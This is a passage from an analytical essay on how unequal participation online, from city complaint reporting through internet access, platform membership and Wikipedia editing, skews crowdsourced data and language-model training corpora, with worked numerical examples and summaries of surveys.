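Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separated the two by using duplicate reports. The first report establishes that a problem exists. Any further reports about it then show how readily residents report a problem that is certainly there. Liu and colleagues counted the further reports from the moment of the first one until the city inspected or worked on the problem, up to a maximum of 100 days. In its simplest form the estimate is:

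reporting rate = number of further reports / total days of waiting

If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average delay before the first report is one divided by this rate.

Suppose two districts, Ashby and Milton, each log 100 damaged trees. Every tree waits 10 days for an inspector, which makes 1,000 days of waiting in each district. During that time Ashby's residents send 200 further reports, a rate of 0.2 a day, so a damaged tree there typically goes unreported for 5 days. Milton's residents send 50, a rate of 0.05 a day, so the typical delay is 20 days. Suppose also that an unreported tree happens to be cleared away after 20 days. The chance that a tree is never reported is e^(−rate × 20), which is 2 percent in Ashby and 37 percent in Milton. The city's log shows 100 damaged trees in each district, but Ashby probably had about 102 and Milton about 158.

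Liu and colleagues applied the full method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between 2017 and 2020, and allowed for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the inspector's assessment of the risk. Residents took an estimated 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, the delays were 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. The gaps between smaller areas were wider, and reporting was about three times as fast in downtown Manhattan as in Queens.

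In New York, reporting was faster in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more college graduates and more white residents. The differences were modest, about 4 to 6 percent for a one-standard-deviation increase in any of these. Some of these relationships differed in Chicago, where Liu and colleagues studied over 900,000 reports, so a pattern of unequal participation in one city may not hold in another.

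The method depends on people reporting independently. It suits fallen trees and potholes, which many strangers pass, but not bedbugs in a flat, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other. It also requires a city to keep duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues checked the method using storms, because they knew roughly when the damage had occurred. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) instead infers unreported floods from reports in neighbouring areas. Water rarely stops at a neighbourhood boundary, so an area with no reports has probably flooded if the areas around it have.

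Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, used city inspections as an outside measure of some problems. They combined 9.6 million New York reports from 2021 to 2023 with about a million inspections, after removing those that residents' complaints had probably prompted. They then trained neural networks to predict conditions in each neighbourhood. Predictions from a network trained only on reports had a correlation of 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings, compared with 0.53 when the training data also included inspections.

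The network trained only on reports was nevertheless better at predicting future reports, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.24. It had learned where people complain, which doesn't reliably show where the streets are bad. A developer who tested it only on more reports would have chosen the wrong network. Among neighbourhoods in equally bad condition, Balachandar and colleagues also found more reporting where residents were richer, better educated and whiter, in line with Liu and colleagues. Older neighbourhoods reported more in this study but less in the study of street trees.

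### What weighting can repair

In post-stratification, a common form of weighting, the analyst sorts the records into groups, finds the average in each group, and combines these averages according to the groups' known shares of the population:

estimate = (0.5 × 70%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 60%

Weighting the posts by region recovers the true support for the road. Each northern post now counts for 10 residents and each southern post for 50. The estimate loses some precision because the weights are unequal, but the 60,000 posts are now about as accurate as a random sample of 33,000 people, compared with a random sample of 54 before weighting.

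The correction works because the analyst knows each bank's population and where each post came from, and because the people who post on each bank have the same views as their neighbours who don't. If the collector has no posts from the south, the correction fails, and citywide support could be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent, depending on what southerners think. Five southern posts would hardly be better, because each would stand for 100,000 people and one person's change of mind would move the estimate by 10 points.

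Weighting also fails if the posts are anonymous, as much of the text on the web effectively is. The analyst could train a program to guess each writer's bank from the wording. Suppose it guesses correctly 80 percent of the time for both banks, whatever the writer thinks of the road. Because northerners write so much more, the 18,000 posts it labels southern would include 10,000 from the north. Weighting by these labels gives 65.1 percent, which removes less than a quarter of the error.

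The hardest failure to detect occurs when people who post differ from others in the same group. Ines and Colin are neighbours on the same bank, so if Colin posts and Ines doesn't, weighting by bank makes his post stand partly for her. Suppose that on both banks the people who post are 10 points more likely to favour the road than their bank as a whole. The raw posts then show 76.7 percent support. Weighting gives each bank its proper share but still shows 70 percent, when the true figure is 60. Weighting can even make an estimate worse. If 62 percent of northern posters and 50 percent of southern posters favoured the road, the raw figure would happen to be right, at 60 percent, and weighting would lower it to 56.

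The vaccine surveys had more than one of these problems. Delphi-Facebook didn't weight by education. People with no more than a high-school education made up 21 percent of its weighted sample but 39 percent of American adults, and they were less likely to have had a vaccine. Household Pulse weighted by education and race and matched the population on both, but it still overestimated vaccine uptake by more than ten points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one wave of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, much as Delphi-Facebook did. Its overestimate rose by one point, to 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11. Most of the difference between these two surveys came from who was in their samples before weighting.

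Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, tested weighting more broadly for the Pew Research Center. They ran three surveys of over 10,000 people each, using panels that people had chosen to join, and compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted results were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. The best weighting procedure reduced this only to about 6 points, and increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people improved the best result by just 0.2 points.

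The choice of characteristics mattered more than the statistical technique. When Mercer and colleagues added political characteristics such as party and voter registration to the usual demographic ones, the average error fell by a further 1.4 points. On questions about political engagement, where the raw error was 22.3 points, weighting on the full set of characteristics cut it to 10.6. The most elaborate techniques were at most 0.3 of a point better on average than raking, a basic method that adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each characteristic in turn. Weighting therefore works best when the analyst knows the characteristics related to both participation and people's answers, but for a web page the analyst may not even know the author's age.

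### A model is not an average

Meng's identity concerns averages over a population, and Meng left predictions about individuals to a separate paper. A language model's task is closer to individual prediction, because it predicts what comes next in a particular context. If the context reveals which bank of the river a writer lives on, the model can learn a different pattern for each bank. With the city's posts labelled by origin, it could learn that about 70 percent of northern posts and 50 percent of southern posts favour the road. If southern posters are typical of their bank, 10,000 southern posts are enough to estimate support there to within about one point, even when the north produces five times as many.

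If one resident in 10,000 speaks a language, even a proportional collection of 60,000 posts contains only six in that language, far too few to learn it from. A developer needs enough examples from such a group, whatever share of the corpus they make up. How many are enough depends on the task and on how much of what the model learns from other groups also applies to this one. Researchers have to test this by varying the groups' shares in the training data.

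The comparison with a survey fits better when the context contains no clue about the group. If a model is given the posts without their origin and must predict whether the next one favours the road, a probability of 66.7 percent minimizes its training penalty. A user who read that figure as the city's opinion would make the same mistake as the analyst who treated the posts as a random sample.

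## Surveys of who is online and who joins which platform

People have to be online before their writing can reach a training corpus. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates in *Facts and Figures 2026* that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet, which leaves about 2 billion offline.

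| Groups compared | Share online in 2026 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% and 32% | 28 |
| Urban and rural residents | 82% and 63% | 2.7 |
| People aged 15 to 24 and everyone else | 86% and 74% | 2.2 |
| Men and women | 79% and 74% | 1.3 |

The odds ratios are calculated here from ITU's rounded percentages, using the formula that DiMaggio and colleagues applied to American households. The gap between rich and poor countries is far larger than the others. It also accounts for part of the urban-rural gap, because a larger share of people in poor countries live in the countryside.

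Most people who are offline live in areas with mobile coverage. According to ITU, 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. About 250 million people don't, so at least 1.7 billion of the 2 billion people offline must have coverage. Many of them have no phone of their own. In low-income countries, 57 percent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, compared with more than 95 percent in high-income countries. Many phone owners in low-income countries are also offline, since far more people there own a phone than use the internet.

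People who are online in low-income countries use much less data, averaging 3.4 gigabytes a month per mobile broadband subscription, compared with 20 gigabytes in high-income countries. The difference in total use is probably wider, because ITU (2025) counts a phone's traffic over home Wi-Fi as fixed broadband, and fixed broadband is more common in rich countries. But traffic is a poor measure of how much people contribute online, because an hour of high-definition video uses more data than years of typing.

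### How ITU makes its estimates

Household surveys are the best source on internet use, but they are expensive and relatively few countries run them. Their results can take two years or more to appear. ITU's statisticians estimate missing figures for past years using regression models based on data that more countries have, such as mobile broadband subscriptions, prices and national income per head. For the current year, they project each country's figure from its own past growth and the growth of countries with similar levels of use. They also draw on the Gallup World Poll and UNICEF's household surveys. In 2026, a team of about ten people at ITU had less than two months to check tens of thousands of data points from governments.

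This method builds part of the income gap into the estimates. If a poor country has no survey, the model estimates its internet use partly from its low income and the high price of mobile data there. Data from countries with surveys support that relationship, so internet use is almost certainly much lower in low-income countries. But the 32 percent figure for those countries is less certain than the 93 percent figure for richer countries, where surveys are more common.

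The urban and rural figures need a further step. Suppose a country reports that half its people are online and 40 percent live in cities, but has no separate figures for city and countryside. The statisticians look at comparable countries to estimate urban use, say 70 percent, and work out the rural figure from what is left:

rural use = (50% − 0.4 × 70%) / 0.6 = 37%

If urban use were really 80 percent, rural use would be only 30 percent. Underestimating urban use therefore leads to overestimating rural use, and vice versa.

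ITU also revises its estimates for earlier years as new data arrive. It first estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024, then raised the figure to 5.8 billion a year later. It has since raised its estimate for 2025 from 6.0 to 6.1 billion. The original figures for 2024 and 2025 would suggest that half a billion people came online in a year, but ITU estimated in its 2025 edition that the increase was about 200 million.

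The figure for low-income countries has changed even more. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put it at 23 percent, nine points below the 2026 figure, while the world figure rose only two points between the two editions. The figure for high-income countries fell from 94 to 93 percent, though it is unlikely that many people there stopped using the internet. Some of the apparent progress in low-income countries may likewise come from revised data, or from changes in which countries count as low-income.

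### Income and devices within countries

National figures don't show differences between people in the same country. A data plan's price is much the same for everyone, so it takes a larger share of a small income. In the median least developed country, ITU's standard mobile plan costs 6.1 percent of average national income per head, about three times the international affordability target of 2 percent. A person living on half the average would have to spend more than 12 percent of their income on the same plan.

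Surveys that include offline people allow a direct comparison of internet access by income. *The Digital Divide among Twitter Users and its Implications for Social Research* (Blank, 2016) used two from 2013. The Oxford Internet Survey interviewed 2,053 people aged 14 and over in Britain, face to face, and the Pew Research Center telephoned 2,252 American adults. If people online and offline were equally willing to state their incomes, Blank's figures imply that about 40 percent of Britons with household incomes under £12,500 were offline, compared with about 3 percent of those with more than £50,000. In the United States, about a third of people with household incomes under $20,000 were offline, compared with 4 percent of those with more than $75,000.

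These gaps have probably narrowed in rich countries. In 2026, 77 percent of Americans with household incomes below $30,000 told Pew Research Center that they used YouTube, so at least that many were online.

There is less evidence about people who have only a phone. Blank and Lutz (2017), in *Representativeness of social media in Great Britain*, analysed the 1,611 internet users in the Oxford survey, some of whom went online mostly by phone. These phone users were more likely to use Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. Compared with them, people who mostly used another device had 0.34 times the odds of using Facebook, 0.40 times the odds of using Instagram and 0.54 times the odds of using Twitter, after adjustment for age, income, skill and other characteristics. The two groups barely differed in their use of LinkedIn.

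Relying on a phone therefore doesn't necessarily keep people off the platforms where developers might collect text. It may affect how much they write there, since Blank notes that Twitter's short messages suited devices with small screens and limited means of typing. But "mostly by phone" includes people who also had a computer, and Britain in 2013 is a poor guide to a country where a shared phone is the only way to get online. Ines and Colin would both count as internet users in ITU's figures, although only Colin has a device to himself.

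### Membership is not random

Social media platforms draw different groups of people. Hargittai (2015) tested this in *Is Bigger Always Better?* with two datasets. According to Northwestern University's *Big Data* (2015), these were a national sample from Pew and Hargittai's own survey, which followed the same educated young adults for several years.

Hargittai ran logistic regressions on the national sample, the same 2013 Pew survey that Blank used, to estimate how each characteristic is related to the odds of using a site when the others are held constant. Blank and Lutz summarize the results for Facebook, LinkedIn and Twitter. Age was the strongest demographic predictor, with younger people more likely to use all three. Women were more likely than men to use Facebook and less likely to use LinkedIn. Black internet users were more likely than white ones to use Twitter and LinkedIn. People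 with high incomes and more education were the most likely to use LinkedIn, but Facebook had no overall socioeconomic gap.

The survey of young adults added a measure of internet skill, which the Pew data lacked. More skilled respondents used different sites from less skilled ones, and the skills people reported helped predict which sites they used years later. It is therefore less likely that people became skilled only by using those sites, though a long-standing interest in computers could explain both their skills and their choice of sites. Use of Twitter and Tumblr also differed by socioeconomic status within this group, so such gaps can appear even among young people who are comfortable online.

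Hargittai's follow-up, *Potential Biases in Big Data* (2018), used another national survey of American adults to examine how many platforms each person used. People of higher socioeconomic status were more likely to be on several, and internet skills were also related to membership. Collecting posts from several platforms may therefore add more text from the same privileged people rather than provide a better cross-section of the public.

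### Six platforms in Britain

Blank and Lutz used twelve characteristics to predict whether each person in the Oxford survey used each of six platforms: Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter, Pinterest, Instagram and Google+ (now closed). The odds of using Twitter rose by 24 percent with each step up a scale of eight income bands, compared with 28 percent for Pinterest and 18 percent for LinkedIn. If the Twitter rate held across the whole scale, people in the top band would have about 4.5 times the odds of using it as people in the bottom band.

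Income had no significant effect on Facebook use, and people with a higher education had less than half the odds of using Facebook that people with no qualifications had. Age, gender, income and education had no significant effect on the use of Google+ or Instagram. Blank and Lutz concluded that these two platforms lacked the demographic bias of the other four, but the evidence for Instagram is weaker than their conclusion implies. Its estimated income effect was 18 percent per step, the same as LinkedIn's, and was not statistically significant only because the estimate was less precise. Some other estimates were also unreliable. Only about 3 percent of the internet users in the survey were on Pinterest, and divorced people appeared to have 19 times the odds of using it that single people had, which Blank and Lutz attributed to small numbers.

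Skill and confidence had separate effects. Each one-point rise on a five-point scale of self-rated skill went with 3.5 times the odds of using Pinterest and 1.4 times the odds of using Instagram. Skill made no significant difference for the other platforms. Confidence, which Blank and Lutz call self-efficacy, predicted use of Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Instagram. They measured it by asking people how sure they were that they could do six things, including making friends online, joining a discussion and uploading photos. People practise these things on social media, so membership may build confidence as well as result from it.

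Regressions like these help explain why people join a platform, but they can understate how much its members differ from the public. Suppose richer people join only because they are more confident online. Once an analyst adjusts for confidence, the income effect disappears, but the members are still richer on average than the public. A developer who collects their posts is still collecting data from this richer group.

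### Twitter users and everyone else

Blank's study of Twitter gives unadjusted figures. It divides the people in each survey into four groups: Twitter users, people who use only other social networks, internet users who use no social network, and people who are offline.

In Britain, 21 percent of Twitter users had household incomes above £40,000, compared with 9 percent of people on other social networks, 8 percent of internet users on no social network, and 1.5 percent of people offline. Education levels varied less among people online. About 35 percent of British Twitter users had a higher education, compared with 27 percent of people on other social networks, 33 percent of internet users on none, and 6 percent of people offline.

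In the United States, 30 to 32 percent of people in each of the three online groups had a college degree, compared with 7 percent of people offline. Low incomes were at least as common among American Twitter users as among other people online. In the regression, however, people with household incomes above $75,000 had about twice the odds of using Twitter as people with incomes below $20,000, while education showed no effect. Hargittai's regression on the same data did show an education effect, so the result depends on what else the analyst adjusts for.

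Twitter users in both countries were young, but Blank's description of them as "young, well-educated, wealthy elites" is otherwise exaggerated. Almost a quarter of British Twitter users had household incomes under £12,500, and about 18 percent were students. In both countries, socioeconomic differences were larger between people online and people offline than between Twitter users and everyone else online.

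The differences between the two countries also limit weighting. A correction for education designed for British tweets would not work for American ones, and Blank found that researchers don't know which country most tweets come from. Twitter, now X, has also changed since 2013, so its current membership needs a new survey.

### American platforms in 2026

In its latest survey, from January to June 2026, Pew asked 5,511 American adults whether they ever used each platform on a list. The table gives the percentage of each group who said yes.

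| Platform | High school or less | Some college | College graduate | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 13 | 29 | 51 | 18 | 45 |
| Reddit | 12 | 27 | 36 | 16 | 36 |
| X | 14 | 20 | 22 | 14 | 24 |
| YouTube | 77 | 87 | 90 | 77 | 90 |
| Facebook | 67 | 74 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| TikTok | 43 | 42 | 28 | 44 | 29 |

LinkedIn and Reddit have the largest education gaps. College graduates are about four times as likely as people with no more than a high-school education to use LinkedIn, and three times as likely to use Reddit. X has a smaller education gap. Its income gap comes mostly from the richest group, since between 14 and 17 percent of people in each of the three income groups below $100,000 use it.

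Facebook has little or no gap by either measure. Its highest and lowest groups differ by one to three percentage points, which may be due to chance, because the survey's overall margin of error is 1.8 points and the margins for smaller groups are wider. YouTube is also close to even, because large majorities of every group use it. Less educated and poorer groups are more likely to use TikTok. In the United States, 59 percent of college graduates now use Instagram, compared with 42 percent of people with no more than a high-school education, although Blank and Lutz had thought it demographically neutral in Britain.

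These percentages are unadjusted, so they don't show that education itself leads people to join. Part of the education gap could come from age differences between the groups, since Reddit use falls from 40 percent of adults under 30 to 6 percent of those aged 65 and over. Whatever its cause, the gap affects the make-up of Reddit's membership.

Pew's survey reaches people whom an online survey would miss. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) describes how, for the 2025 round, the polling firm SSRS posted invitations to a random sample of home addresses, then sent paper questionnaires to households that hadn't replied online. Of the 5,022 people who took part, 2,331 answered on paper and 342 by phone. The response rate was only 29 percent, so people who answered may differ from people who didn't, even after Pew weighted the results by education and other characteristics.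 Reddit use showed a similar education gap in this round, with about 40 percent of college graduates and 15 percent of people with no more than a high-school education using the site.

Lower-income Americans are more likely than upper-income Americans to use YouTube every day, even though they are less likely to use it at all. In a separate survey of 5,123 adults in early 2025, Gottfried and Park found that 53 percent of lower-income Americans used YouTube daily, compared with 43 percent of upper-income Americans. For Facebook, the shares were 58 and 45 percent. X had no clear income gap in daily use, at 10 and 11 percent.

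The effect on training data depends on which platforms developers can collect from. Developers have used Reddit users' upvotes to help choose web pages, and Reddit has one of the largest education gaps. Facebook's membership comes closest to matching American adults by income and education, but Facebook blocks Common Crawl, so a corpus built from the open web leaves it out.

### From members to posts

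Pew counts people as Reddit users if they ever use it, even if they only read, so how much each user writes has to be measured separately. *Non-representative*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two separate sources of bias: the people on a platform may differ from the public, and some of them may do far more there than others. Blank cites an estimate that 44 percent of Twitter users had never sent a tweet.

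The two biases multiply. For any group, the average amount of text per person is:

text per person = share who are members × average text per member

If Reddit members in both groups wrote the same amount, Pew's figures would mean that college graduates produce three times as much text per person as people with no more than a high-school education. If graduate members wrote twice as much as members in the other group, the ratio would be six to one. If they wrote a third as much, the gap would disappear. Membership surveys alone can't show which of these ratios is closest to the truth.

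In the Oxford survey that Blank used, British Twitter users did an average of 30 out of 43 online activities, while other internet users did 20. Some of the largest gaps were in producing content. Twitter users were 34 percentage points more likely to blog or keep a website, and 30 points more likely to post videos or other creative work. People who join one platform seem more likely to publish elsewhere too, although Twitter users were much younger and these comparisons don't adjust for age.

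Most of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States, which together have about 5 percent of the world's population. Results from the two countries differ enough that neither can represent the other, let alone a low-income country where two thirds of people are offline. ITU's figures cover such countries, but they measure internet use, not platform membership, and are often estimated with models. Comparable surveys of who joins Facebook or Reddit, by income and education, would be hard to produce in countries where governments seldom have a recent survey of who is online.

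## Studies of who writes, edits and labels

According to an old rule of thumb, 90 percent of a site's users only read, 9 percent contribute occasionally, and 1 percent produce most of the content. Data from Reddit and Twitter support the rule, and frequent posters differ from occasional ones in the sentiment of what they write. If the few who write were a random sample of everyone, this concentration alone would not tilt a corpus towards any social group. Researchers can test whether they are with surveys that include people who never post.

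### Class and kinds of content

In *The digital production gap*, Schradie (2011) used 17 Pew surveys of more than 41,000 American adults from 2000 to 2008 to examine ten ways of contributing online, including websites, blogs, discussion forums and social media. According to *Elite viewpoints dominate online content* (2011), a news report on the study, college graduates were 1.5 times as likely as high-school graduates to blog, twice as likely to post photos and videos, and three times as likely to post a rating or comment. Fewer than 10 percent of Americans took part in most of the ten activities.

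The digital divide may explain some of this. College graduates were also more likely than high-school graduates to be online, so if the comparison counts offline people as non-bloggers, access could account for much or all of the blogging gap. Access would less easily explain a ratio of three. Schradie also found a gap among people who were online, and thought the main reason was control of digital tools. Colin has that control because he has his own laptop, but Ines, who has only a one-third share of a phone, does not.

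Race followed a different pattern from class. Black Americans were less likely than white Americans to be online, but those who were online were more likely to blog. In *The AI Gap and Digital Production Inequality*, Schradie argues that people with more income and education still dominate the online content used to train language models. The argument is plausible, but it relies on survey papers from 2011 and 2012 rather than current data on who writes online.

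In 2013 Blank used a random sample of the British population to challenge the idea of a single class gap in content production. Blank applied principal component analysis, which groups activities the same people tend to do, and found three groups: "skilled content", "social and entertainment content" and "political content". Only political content was more common among people of high status. Status made no difference to skilled content, and people of lower status were more likely to produce social and entertainment content.

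The two researchers then argued over method. Blank suspected that Schradie's result came partly from pooling surveys taken years apart, because differences between the surveys can look like differences between people. Schradie answered that a single survey covering many of the activities also showed inequality. Blank also criticized the main table in Schradie's 2011 paper, which took its significance levels from one statistical model and its estimated probabilities from a more complex one. The table showed a significant gap between high-school and college graduates for six of the ten activities, but the complex model showed one for only two.

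That drop is weaker evidence against an education gap than it looks, because the complex model lets the gap change over time and the coefficient describes it at one point rather than on average. Still, readers of the table could not have known that its columns came from different models.

In a reply, *The digital production gap in Great Britain*, Schradie objected that Blank had confused online activities with online content. Posting videos, for example, takes skill but did not count as skilled content. Schradie also suggested that the two studies might disagree because they covered different countries, years and age groups, and because Blank looked at internet users while Schradie looked at the general public.

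Later American data resemble Blank's pattern more than Schradie's. For *Do the Online Activities of Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Mirror Those of…*, Shaw and Hargittai (2021) surveyed 1,512 adults from a national panel in 2016 and 1,204 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In the combined data, college graduates' odds of voting in an online political poll were 2.2 times those of people with no more than a high-school education, and their odds of signing an online petition were 1.6 times as high. They were no more likely to ask or answer questions in a forum, and their odds of posting a video publicly were about a quarter lower. Income made no significant difference to any of these activities.

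These estimates control for internet skill, which can hide part of the gap between graduates and non-graduates, as it can with platform membership. Each one-point rise on a five-point scale of self-rated skill was associated with 1.3 to 1.6 times the odds of posting in forums, on question-and-answer sites or by video. If graduates are also more skilled, the gap without this control would favour them more than the figures above suggest.

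### Who edits Wikipedia

Developers add Wikipedia to training corpora as a trusted source, so its editors may influence models more than most writers do. The usual figure for its gender gap, that fewer than 13 percent of editors are women, is too low. It comes from a 2008 survey of people who chose to take part. In *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited*, Hill and Shaw (2013) noted that women made up only 39.9 percent of American readers in the same survey, which suggested that women had been less willing to answer it. After correcting for this, they estimated that women made up 16 percent of editors worldwide and 23 percent in the United States, where the uncorrected figure was 18 percent.

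A survey of Wikipedia editors can't show what keeps other people from editing, so Hargittai and Shaw (2015), in *Mind the Skills Gap*, studied a group chosen without regard to Wikipedia. They gave paper questionnaires to first-year students at a diverse urban university in 2009 and surveyed 547 of them again in 2012, when they were 21 or 22. Of these, 99 percent had read Wikipedia, but only 28 percent had ever edited it, even counting a single corrected mistake. Twelve percent had done any kind of editing more than once, and fewer than 5 percent had done any kind four or more times.

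Some students had edited only because a teacher told them to. Among students who had never had such an assignment, 32 percent of the men and 13 percent of the women had edited. Among all students, the shares were 38 and 21 percent, so assignments seem to have narrowed the relative gap.

Hargittai and Shaw then compared students while holding other characteristics constant. Only gender, internet skill and having had a class assignment predicted editing. White students and students with better educated parents had edited more often, but neither difference remained significant after the adjustment. The students are unlikely to have become skilled simply by editing, because the skill scores came from 2009 and the editing question from 2012, and the result held when Hargittai and Shaw allowed for editing before 2009.

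Men and women with low skill were equally unlikely to edit. The gender gap appeared at about the average level of skill and widened above it, so the most likely editors were highly skilled men. The widening is only suggestive, because the statistical test for it was not significant. The study also measured skill by how well students said they understood 27 internet terms, and women tend to rate themselves lower than men of equal ability. But the students' stated confidence in editing Wikipedia made no difference, so a general lack of confidence doesn't easily explain the result.

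All these students had got into the same university, so differences in education could explain little. Shaw and Hargittai (2018), in *The Pipeline of Online Participation Inequalities*, studied about 1,500 American adults of all ages and divided the path to editing into four stages: hearing of Wikipedia, visiting it, learning that anyone can edit it, and editing it. People drop out at every stage. Redi, Page and colleagues (2018), in *Why people don't contribute to Wikipedia*, report that 83 percent of internet users had visited the site and 68 percent knew that they could edit it. If everyone who knew this had also visited, nearly a fifth of visitors didn't know that they could edit it.

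Different characteristics mattered at different stages:

| Characteristic | Heard of it and visited it | Knew that anyone can edit | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, internet skill, younger age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender | No | Yes, fewer women knew | Yes, fewer women edited |

Income and racial background helped explain the early stages but did not predict who became an editor. A study confined to editors and readers would therefore miss the effect of income, because it would exclude people who never became readers. Part of the gender gap arises among women who don't know that editing is possible, so the way editors treat newcomers can't fully explain the gap, and improving it wouldn't help these women.

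*Participation inequalities on Pinterest* (Fuchs, 2024) applied the same stages to an image-sharing site, using the national half of the 2016 survey. Of these adults, 88.6 percent had heard of Pinterest, 63.8 percent had visited it, and 48.8 percent had or used to have an account. Only 30.6 percent had ever saved another user's picture there, and 21.7 percent had added a page from elsewhere on the web. Age, gender and skill were again strongly related to taking part, but on Pinterest women were in the majority. Even active users may add little new content. In an earlier data set that Fuchs describes, users had uploaded only 5 percent of the content directly, and the rest came from other websites.

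Men do not contribute more to every kind of online content. Schradie's *The Gendered Digital Production Gap* found that American men and women differed in five of six kinds of content creation, with men more likely to produce content and women more likely to consume it. But in Shaw and Hargittai's 2016 data, women's odds of asking or answering questions in a forum were about 1.6 times men's, after adjustment for skill and other characteristics.

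### Who speaks up about a topic

Who posts also depends on the topic. Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, call it participation bias when the people who discuss a topic on a platform differ from its users as a whole, whether or not those users resemble the public.

Their case was gun control on Twitter, whose American users were 60 percent Democrats and 35 percent Republicans. Users rarely state their party, so the three Dartmouth researchers inferred the mix from the opinions in about 3 million tweets. In a 2019 poll, 86 percent of Democratic men, 92 percent of Democratic women, 20 percent of Republican men and 26 percent of Republican women thought controlling gun violence more important than protecting gun rights. If people post the views they would give a pollster, then:

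support among posters = w₁ × 86% + w₂ × 92% + w₃ × 20% + w₄ × 26%

Each w is the unknown share of posters who belong to that group. One equation can't determine four shares, so Pokhriyal and colleagues used eight poll questions and looked for the shares that best fitted all eight. Software infers each tweet's position, often incorrectly, so they used a probabilistic model that allows for these errors and starts from what researchers already know about the platform's users.

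An estimated 59 percent of the people tweeting about guns were Republicans and 41 percent were Democrats, even though Twitter users overall leaned Democratic. Men made up 53 percent of the people tweeting about guns, compared with half of all Twitter users. Correcting these tweets for Twitter's Democratic lean would give extra weight to Republicans, who were already overrepresented in the discussion, and make the error worse.

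The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that posters think like the rest of their group. Suppose, in a simplified version with one question, that 89 percent of Democrats and 23 percent of Republicans favour gun control, and that half of the posters do. If posters are typical of their parties, 41 percent of them must be Democrats. But if only 76 percent of the Democrats who post and 5 percent of the Republicans who post favour gun control, 63 percent of posters would be Democrats, the same share as among Twitter members who belong to either party. Democrats and Republicans on Twitter would then be equally likely to post, and within each party opponents of gun control would be more likely to post than supporters.

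Pokhriyal and colleagues tested the model on simulated platforms, where its estimates were off by about 3 percentage points on average. But the simulated users held typical views for their group, so the test could not expose this weakness. A separate method that guesses gender from names and photos put the share of men at 57 percent, which supports the estimate for gender. The estimate for party had only indirect support, from a 2019 Pew poll in which Republicans were 3.4 times as likely as Democrats to say they visited websites about guns at least sometimes. Pokhriyal said in Dartmouth's *Defining Participation Bias in Social Media* that the method also needs a survey on the same topic, which rules out most topics people write about.

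Either way, opinions among the people tweeting about guns differed from what one would expect given the platform's membership. The study covered party and gender but not income or education, so it does not estimate how socioeconomic status affects who speaks up.

### How the gaps compound

Suppose two towns, Alton and Burley, have 1,000 residents each and share an online forum. Alton's residents are somewhat more likely than Burley's to go on from each step to the next.

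| | Alton | Burley | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 950 (95%) | 800 (80%) | 1.19 |
| Members of the forum | 380 (40% of those online) | 200 (25%) | 1.6 |
| Posters | 38 (10% of members) | 10 (5%) | 2 |
| Posts | 760 (20 per poster) | 100 (10 per poster) | 2 |

No ratio is above 2, but multiplied together they come to 7.6. Alton writes 760 of the 860 posts, or 88 percent.

If a government programme brought Burley's internet access up to 95 percent, and the newly connected residents joined and posted at the same rates as their neighbours, Burley would produce about 119 posts and Alton's share would fall only to 86.5 percent. Closing the membership gap alone would reduce Alton's share to 83 percent, and closing either of the posting gaps alone would reduce it to 79 percent. If those three gaps closed but the access gap remained, Alton's share would be 54 percent.

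Access matters little here because most people in Burley are already online. If 93 percent of people in Alton and 32 percent in Burley were online, as ITU estimates for high-income and low-income countries, and the other rates stayed the same, Alton would write 95 percent of the posts, or about 19 for each Burley post. Closing that access gap would reduce the ratio to about 6 to 1, but Alton would still write 86.5 percent of the posts.

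The gaps can also offset each other. Suppose Burley's members were twice as likely to post as Alton's, as might happen with the social and entertainment content in Blank's study, and posters in both towns wrote equally often. Alton's residents would then write 49 percent of the posts, despite the town's lead in access and membership.

Post counts do not show how few people wrote the posts. In the original example, 48 of the 2,000 residents write everything. If Burley had one more enthusiast, who wrote 660 posts, the towns would have equal numbers of posts, but that person would have written 87 percent of Burley's text. A developer who checked only each town's share of the posts would miss this.

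### Video and private messages

More people seem to contribute now than in Schradie's data. In the 2016 survey, 39 percent of the national panel had ever posted a video publicly, and 47 percent had asked or answered a question in a forum. The comparison with "fewer than 10 percent" is rough, because the questions differ from Pew's earlier ones and the panel answered online. Video may also have brought in more contributors with less education. Graduates in that survey were less likely to post it, and less educated Americans are now more likely than graduates to use TikTok.

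Little of this reaches a text corpus through an ordinary web crawl. A text crawler may collect a video's title, caption and comments, but not what the person says unless someone has published a transcript. A developer who has the video can transcribe the speech with software. Private messages, like Ines's voice message to her cousin, are even harder to collect. If she instead posted a video of herself straightening a wheel, she would count as a contributor in a survey, but her explanation might still be missing from a text corpus.

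Online contribution may have become more equal even though written training text has not. Testing whether the text has become more equal requires examining the text itself, because surveys record whether people have ever posted, not how many words they wrote or where.

### People paid to label

Companies choose and pay their labellers, so they can change who labels data more easily than who writes on the web. Many researchers have used Mechanical Turk to collect survey answers and labels, and Shaw and Hargittai's 2016 comparison shows how its American workers differed from a national panel.

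| | Mechanical Turk workers | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 33.8 | 48.7 |
| Average household income | $51,500 | $71,500 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 56% | 43% |
| High school or less | 11% | 26% |
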